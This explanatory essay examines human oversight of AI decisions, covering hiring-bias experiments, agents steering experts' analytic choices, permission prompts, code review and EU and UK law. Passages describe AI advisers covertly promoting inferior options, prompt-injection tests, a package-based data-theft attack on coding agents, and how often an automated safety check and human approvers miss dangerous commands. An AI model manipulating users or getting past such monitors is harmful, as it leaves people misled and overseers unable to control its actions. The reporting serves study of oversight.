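The recruiter treats both groups identically, but applicants from A are three times as likely to get an interview. To interview four from each group, the recruiter would have to pick 80% of the shortlisted Bs and 27% of the As. Anyone who audited only the recruiter's choices would see that as favouritism towards B. The recruiter would also need to know that the original pool was evenly split, which the shortlist doesn't show.

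### Recommendations with a racial bias

Recruiters might correct a biased recommendation when they can see all the candidates. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online in the US. Participants read a job description and five résumés: two from white men, two from equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one from a clearly unqualified candidate. They had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two.

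Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that were even-handed, mildly biased or severely biased. The AI was simulated, but its mild bias either matched or reversed the bias the researchers had measured in the three real language models. The jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

| What the AI favoured | AI's rate of favouring white men | Participants' rate, high-status jobs | Participants' rate, low-status jobs |
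|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neither group | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| White men, mildly | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Other men, mildly | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| White men only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Other men only | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was mild. When it was severe, they resisted a little but still favoured the group the AI's recommendations favoured 85% to 91% of the time.

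These rates may overstate how far people would follow bad advice. The four qualified candidates were equally good by design, so a participant who used the AI's choice as a tie-breaker lost nothing. The experiment doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because the AI recommended another. The participants were also not professional recruiters. In 15% of trials they picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers excluded those trials.

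Mild bias would be hard for even a careful professional to catch, though. A fair system could also recommend interviewing two white men and one Black man. The bias shows only across many shortlists, but a recruiter signs off on one at a time. More attention to each case therefore won't remove this limit on the third condition, the ability to tell right from wrong.

To look for ways to reduce the effect, Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, before screening anyone. Taking the test first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes about job status by about 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The shift also wasn't specific to biased recommendations, so it is poor evidence that the test helps people resist an AI. The paper therefore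 supports a weaker claim than University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), which says that bias dropped by 13% in this group.

How much the AI swayed participants depended partly on their opinion of it. Those who called its recommendations unimportant hardly changed their choices when its severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as by favouring white men for well-paid jobs. When equally severe bias went against the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49 percentage points. They may have recognised only the first kind of bias. Previous hiring experience didn't detectably help.

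### A better AI and less effort

Professional recruiters also respond to how good they think the software is. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) begins with a model of why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version, a recruiter can always get the right answer by checking a résumé, but checking is worth the effort only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. A recruiter whose AI is right 75% of the time checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the recruiter checks nothing and gets 15% wrong.

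To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so the right answer was known for every applicant, including those a recruiter rejected. Some recruiters had no AI, while the others had one of three versions and were told roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practised with feedback before reviewing the 32 applications that counted. The figures below are estimates from the paper's regressions.

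| AI assistance | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as those with no AI. So it would be more accurate to say the weaker AI made people work harder than to say the better one made them lazy. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, how many times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application, didn't differ significantly.

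The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point gap between 75% and 74% could easily be chance. On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06). In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figure did.

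Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, but recruiters brought that down to 74%, so they spoiled about 11 more recommendations per 100 than they fixed. Even with a perfect AI, they rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Collins would take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

I think Dell'Acqua is right about this task, but few employers could safely apply his advice. He knew the AI was 85% accurate because every applicant had taken a maths test. An employer can rarely measure its filter this way because of the selective labels problem, and most jobs need more than one measurable skill.

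If less accurate software keeps reviewers alert, an employer could in theory choose worse software on purpose, but that choice would be hard to defend to the applicants the software wrongly rejected. The employer could instead pay reviewers to stay alert, but Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that motivating people to oversee an AI may cost more as the AI becomes more reliable.

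### Recommendations that come with reasons

A field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, tested whether reviewers judge a recommendation better when the software explains it, as employers might hope. The task was much like first-round hiring. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity, passing or failing each against a list of criteria. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with its recommendation and a written reason.

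Screeners with either kind of AI help were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI advised failing an entry on an objective criterion, adding a reason made no difference to how often screeners followed the advice. On subjective criteria, screeners followed explained advice 12 percentage points more often than unexplained advice, and the experts were as susceptible as everyone else.

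A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that AI help made screeners 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI. That figure is the effect of AI help in general, not the effect of giving reasons specifically. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than people alone, as judged against in-depth expert evaluations, but giving reasons did not improve decisions further. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes a harsher conclusion from the researchers, that unexplained recommendations improved decisions and explained ones did not.

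On a pass-or-fail decision, each extra agreement with the AI either removes an error or adds one. If reasons raise agreement but leave quality unchanged, about half of the extra agreements must be with bad advice. Screeners would have done better by accepting more advice at random from an AI that is usually right. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest change in quality, but reasons clearly didn't help screeners pick out the AI's mistakes.

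GPT-4 generates the recommendation and the reason by the same process, so the reason is not independent evidence, and a wrong recommendation can come with a reason as fluent as a right one. A recruiter can check a statement that an applicant has no nursing licence, but has much less to check when the statement is that an applicant "lacks leadership potential", and may accept it by default because it sounds confident. Lane and colleagues found that agreement depended on how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across criteria, but reasons can be both and still be false.

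Screeners who clicked more while considering the AI's objective grounds for failing an entry were more likely to overrule it, especially when its output included reasons. Reading more closely may have helped them find mistakes, or those who already disagreed may have been looking for evidence to support their view.

The AI influenced screeners most when it advised rejection. Mistaken rejections are the worse error in a first screening round, because later judges can still turn down a weak entry that passes but will never see a strong one that was rejected. The researchers also found signs that written reasons led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

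### Who made the decision?

According to a survey that Kyra Wilson cites, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools say they reject nobody without human review. The figure doesn't show what that review involves. It could include a recruiter glancing at a ranked list and rejecting everyone below the thirtieth name. The claim that a person decides still has legal value for employers and software vendors.

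New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. But it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit.

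A shortlist arguably still meets the test, because the score alone decided the outcome for every applicant the recruiter never read about. But the employer is the first to judge whether it does, and applicants can't see how much the score counted. The audit would compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, which is where the skew arose in the 400-applicant example. A nominal human decision can therefore spare an employer the one check that would have revealed the problem. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

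Software companies cite the human decision to argue that someone else was responsible for any discrimination. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, alleges that Workday's software discriminated against him on all three grounds. He sued in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

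In May 2025 the federal court in Northern California provisionally let applicants join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to refuse those classes and break up the age group. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and said that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and has not ruled on whether the software discriminated.

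Part of Workday's argument is reasonable. The software's influence probably does vary from job to job, since an employer might switch the ranking off, read every application regardless of score, or stop at number 30. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. That may be true, but rejected applicants cannot tell whether they were turned down by a person or because of a ranking.

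Bot Mutiny also reports Workday's point that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected, so their accounts would look alike either way. Comparing rejection rates among all applicants, with and without the features, would be more informative, as would records of which applications a recruiter opened before rejecting them.

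## People approving the work of AI agents

Someone who approves the work of an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a task in many steps, usually sees a single proposal, whereas a recruiter with a shortlist can at least compare 20 people. There may have been several good ways to fix a bug or analyse a dataset, but the agent has dropped all but one before the sign-off.

### Formal and real authority

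Economists studied this kind of approval before AI agents existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In its model, a manager has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate can propose one. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If the manager has studied the projects, she picks the one that is best for her. If only the subordinate has studied them, she approves his proposal, provided their interests overlap enough, so he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

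The reviewer approves because that is the best decision she can make with what she knows, not because she is careless. Telling her to be more vigilant won't help unless she also gathers information of her own.

The supervisor may have little reason to check her subordinate's proposals. Like the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model, she gains less from checking as the proposals get better. Here, their quality depends on the subordinate's interests as well as his ability, because he may fail to find a good project or may prefer one that doesn't suit her.

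### One proposal or nothing

Even a well-informed reviewer has limited control if she can only accept or reject. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this problem in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, officials put a spending proposal to voters, and spending goes to a fixed fallback level if the voters reject it.

Suppose an approver wants spending of 50, and spending will be 20 if she rejects the proposal. She will accept anything up to 80, because 80 is no further from 50 than 20 is. A proposer who wants 100 therefore proposes 80 and gets it. The approver understands the proposal perfectly but ends up no better off than if she had rejected it.

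The proposer has more power when the fallback is worse for the approver. With a fallback of 40 he could get only 60, and with a fallback of zero he would get the full 100. For someone reviewing an agent's work, the fallback is often poor, because rejection can mean throwing away hours of work or missing a deadline. Being able to amend the proposal helps the approver a lot. If she could change it to 50 at a cost equivalent to 10 units of spending, she would accept nothing above 60.

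Both models assume that the proposer has preferences. Whether an AI agent has any is debatable, but it can consistently favour some options over others, which has much the same effect on what gets approved.

### Analysts and the coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to estimate whether an advice programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

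The analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) reproduces them in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time | Compare levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
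| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent was instructed to make an honest case for its side, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly pointed the other way.

A coin flip decided which side the agent took, and the analysts chose that side 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. In their later explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

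A coin flip also set the agent's side on the final recommendation. The effect there was only 17 percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent's sides on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, whereas always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence. If it holds up, an analyst who scrutinises only the agent's conclusion is checking after the earlier choices have already shaped the recommendation.

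The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting the agent's suggestion. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. These analysts resemble Aghion and Tirole's uninformed manager.

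When an analyst defers to the agent this way, it does harm if other people treat the analyst's signature as an independent judgment. When the agent was not assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If ten analysts used it and reached the same conclusion, the cooperative's board might think it had ten independent opinions when it had something closer to one.

The trial has several limits. Few real agents are told to argue for one side, and the analysts worked on a single task with invented data. They knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

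Agents can also lean one way without an experimenter steering them. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI analysts with the same data and hypothesis disagreed even about the direction of an effect, and their conclusions varied with the underlying model and the persona in its instructions. Users can reduce such leanings by supplying information, but only if they already know what the right analysis looks like. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose analysis of medical data depended on whether the researchers called the exposure a vaccine. The label mattered less when the researchers specified which effect to estimate and which variables came after the exposure.

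People may also follow advice that is clearly worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers raised preferences for the inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, yet more than three quarters of participants called them helpful. The participants were ordinary consumers, however, and the trial of professional analysts didn't test whether analysts would accept a bad option.

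### Better work, less control

The analysts seem to have done better work with the agent than others did without it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The comparison is less solid than the coin-flip result. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that only 11 people worked without AI, all by choice. The percentages therefore represent about six flawed analyses out of 11 without AI and three out of 50 with it, and the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. Still, the gap is large, and the trial does not show that the agent made the analyses worse.

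A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), found a less favourable pattern among 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more willing to finish less, break the task into parts and scrutinise the agent's output. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker ones may simply have delegated more.

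Both results are compatible with the agent being good at routine statistics and code. An agent can remove many of the mistakes people make unaided and still leave mistakes the user isn't equipped to find.

### Permission prompts

Coding agents often ask the user for approval before they run a command that could delete files or send data elsewhere. A developer may give dozens or hundreds of these small sign-offs in a day.

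Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people respond to an AI agent's approval prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, but nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, which automatically decides whether a command can go ahead.

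| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table also suggests that a person would add little to the check. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, the testers stopped six, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts a day would probably be more alert, but even the testers who had seen few prompts missed more than four in five.

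The testers may have been less careful than developers are at work, because they had no code of their own to lose. The result for the automated check is also incomplete, since Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the experiment. A check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones. The check is clearly more selective than that in practice, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, include a blocked action.

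In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. The experiment suggests that many users approve out of habit, although such a low rejection rate could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are safe. The harm that gets through depends on both how many dangerous commands the agent proposes and what share of them the user catches.

People treat plans very differently from commands, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Plans may need changing more often than commands do. But a plan also describes what the user wants to achieve, which the user knows better than the agent, and rejecting one wastes little work because the agent hasn't started yet. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback is good and the proposal is easy to amend.

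Many users no longer read approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. For these users, an automated check replaces almost no human review.

### Who has tested the automated check?

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, because the automated check lets agents work longer without interruption. Its evidence from real use is weaker than its evidence from the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of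 work.

Two outside organisations have tested the check, each working with Anthropic. One of them, Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the final test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo designed them to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

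Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs. It covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models running with the check. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the test provides little evidence of what the check adds.

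The developer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than asking people to approve every action, but wants more independent confirmation. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also describes an attack that he thinks no version of the check could stop, in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to download a second package that steals data. Tests by groups unconnected to Anthropic are hard to find.

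Since August 14, 2026, the check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. It lets through commands it classifies as safe and blocks the others, after which the agent usually finds another way or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The user therefore cannot stop a dangerous command that the check wrongly classifies as safe. As with the unread mammograms in Córdoba, the results may be better overall even though nobody oversees that part of the work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

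### Code review at twice the volume

Finished code usually goes through another sign-off, in which a colleague reviews the proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the number of changes per developer had roughly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of them.

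| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the increase in code added without human review, because the company's total number of changes also grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

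Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps the automated reviews worked, or the missing human reviews would have caught little. He and colleagues take the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals miss many defects and do not measure how hard the code will be to maintain. There is also a mild form of the selective labels problem, because somebody has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and that is less likely when nobody has read the code.

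AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. Human review declined mainly because of the volume of work, which is a problem of time and so belongs under "power to act".

Public code shows similar gaps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. The review rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with AI use, but that gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for who contributed the changes. For the heaviest users of agents, the rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% for those contributors before agents came into use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

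*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers also closed most joint human and AI changes without an explicit review. Surprisingly, changes from people with little ownership of the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. Some of these projects are probably hobbies or experiments where a missing review matters little.

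Human reviewers increasingly depend on AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used AI to understand a change or guide their review, 25% to decide which parts of the code to focus on, and 13% to choose between pull requests. This may be a sensible way to cope with the volume, but a reviewer who reads an AI summary of AI-written code has less independent evidence than one who reads the code, and may never look at the parts the AI ranked as unimportant.

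### How agent design weakens the reviewer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes tired reviewers and cursory reviews partly to how companies build agents. It argues that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users must pursue their own goal while judging each step, anticipating side effects and tracking a changing plan. Repeated requests for approval produce "approval fatigue". Over months, people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

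The evidence is stronger for fatigue within a session than for lasting skill loss. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about fatigue. The claim about skill loss relies more on evidence from other kinds of automation, early studies of chatbots and developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues present their paper as a position paper, and no one has yet followed agent users for years to see whether their catch rate falls.

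In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh attribute weak oversight of AI agents to what companies choose to build. They say a user needs to understand the system, observe its actions, control it, and be able to intervene in time. Companies tend to supply the last of these, with pause buttons and approval prompts, because a prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done. But users can't tell when to pause an agent if they don't know what it has done.

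Giving users more information is not enough either. In one test that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. A user could have checked the answer much faster with a map and a list of presidents.

A reviewer who checks only an agent's answer can miss a faulty method. In a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers asked an agent to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, but when the researchers read through its steps, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group, which happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".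 The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer for another group of flies.

The same researcher had a better check for a different task, classifying the flies' leg movements. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for that pattern before trusting anything the agent built on the data. The plot took seconds to read, and it tested the agent's work against something he knew about flies. But it could not catch every mistake, such as an error that shifted every label by one video frame.

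Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add deliberate pauses at important moments and that employers rotate reviewers and keep their skills in use. Anthropic responded to the same fatigue by taking people out of most routine approvals. The two approaches can be combined, since reviewers who see fewer prompts can give each one more attention. They conflict over how much effort to spend on making people better reviewers. The answer depends on how far good design can raise the catch rate from 13.6%. Nobody seems to have tested this with seeded errors in an agent built the way Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

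*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task and proposes human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. It also proposes relaxing the approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Reliability would have to be measured independently of the approvals, because if users catch only one dangerous command in seven, an agent could propose seven and have only one on its record.

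## What the law counts as a human decision

Many rules on automated decisions apply only if no person takes part. A company can therefore avoid them by adding a sign-off, even if the reviewer never catches a mistake. Similarly, an employer in New York can avoid a bias audit by saying that its recruiters make the decisions. Courts and lawmakers have responded by asking how much the person actually contributes.

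### Article 22 and the Uber fine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when a decision about an individual is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or significantly affects the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with adequate safeguards authorises it, or if the person consents.

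In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million, mainly for breaking this rule. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and shut them out permanently if their ratings stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

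Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". But a company could meet that demand by paying someone to confirm each suspension after glancing at the software's output. On a literal reading, the decision would no longer be "solely" automated, but the drivers would be hardly better off.

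European regulators reject the literal reading of the law, under which any human involvement would be enough. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes their 2018 guidance, which requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". This requirement is harder to enforce than a ban on decisions with no person involved, because outsiders can rarely tell how a reviewer reached a decision.

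### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether SCHUFA had made an automated decision or had only supplied information for the bank's decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's reasoning that there would otherwise be "a risk of circumventing Article 22". Without this rule, the bank could say its staff had made the decision, and SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, could deny having made one.

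The ruling matters for triage because the court considered how the filter affected the outcome rather than who signed off. The case concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor's hiring score if recruiters reject almost everyone below a certain number.

The court didn't specify how much reliance is too much. It worked from the German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A refusal rate alone is as poor a measure of checking as an override rate. A bank that studies every file may still refuse almost everyone with a low score, because nearly all of them would default.

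### What the AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of any system it classes as high-risk, even when a person makes the final decision. These systems include CV-sorting software and some credit scoring, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

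Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt the provision will do much as written. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. A provider might treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

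Awareness is also hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show bias, since careful reviewers make mistakes too. An investigator would need many decisions and a way to know which were right. In hiring, people may not agree on what a fair result is. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest experts could look at the time stamps on decisions. That would expose a doctor who denies a claim in 1.2 seconds, but not one who takes a minute and still accepts the software's mistakes.

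Some systems are exempt from Article 14. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on software that is only supposed to support them. But the Act always treats a system in a listed field as high-risk if it profiles people, so the exemption shouldn't cover most software that ranks applicants.

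Complying with the AI Act doesn't settle whether a decision counts as human under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an organisation could train its reviewers and warn them about automation bias, but still rely on an automated score so heavily that Article 22 applies.

### No high-risk duties until December 2027

As of December 2026, none of these high-risk duties applies. The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on July 27, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

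| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services | December 2, 2027 |
| AI built into products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act also has a grace period for systems already on the market, so some older filters may escape the duties for longer.

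The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as causes. By October, one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing since updated. The Omnibus also weakened a duty concerning reviewers' skill. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development.

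In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while Laux and Ruschemeier want its duties on human oversight to go further.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, and don't cover earlier decisions.

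The Act also makes automated decisions easier to use. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to the law blog Inside Privacy. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

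These safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so adding a person can leave someone with fewer rights. Under these provisions, a job applicant whose CV nobody read can demand that a person look at it, but an applicant whose CV a recruiter considered cannot, even if the recruiter relied heavily on the software's ranking. Whether the safeguards apply therefore depends largely on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

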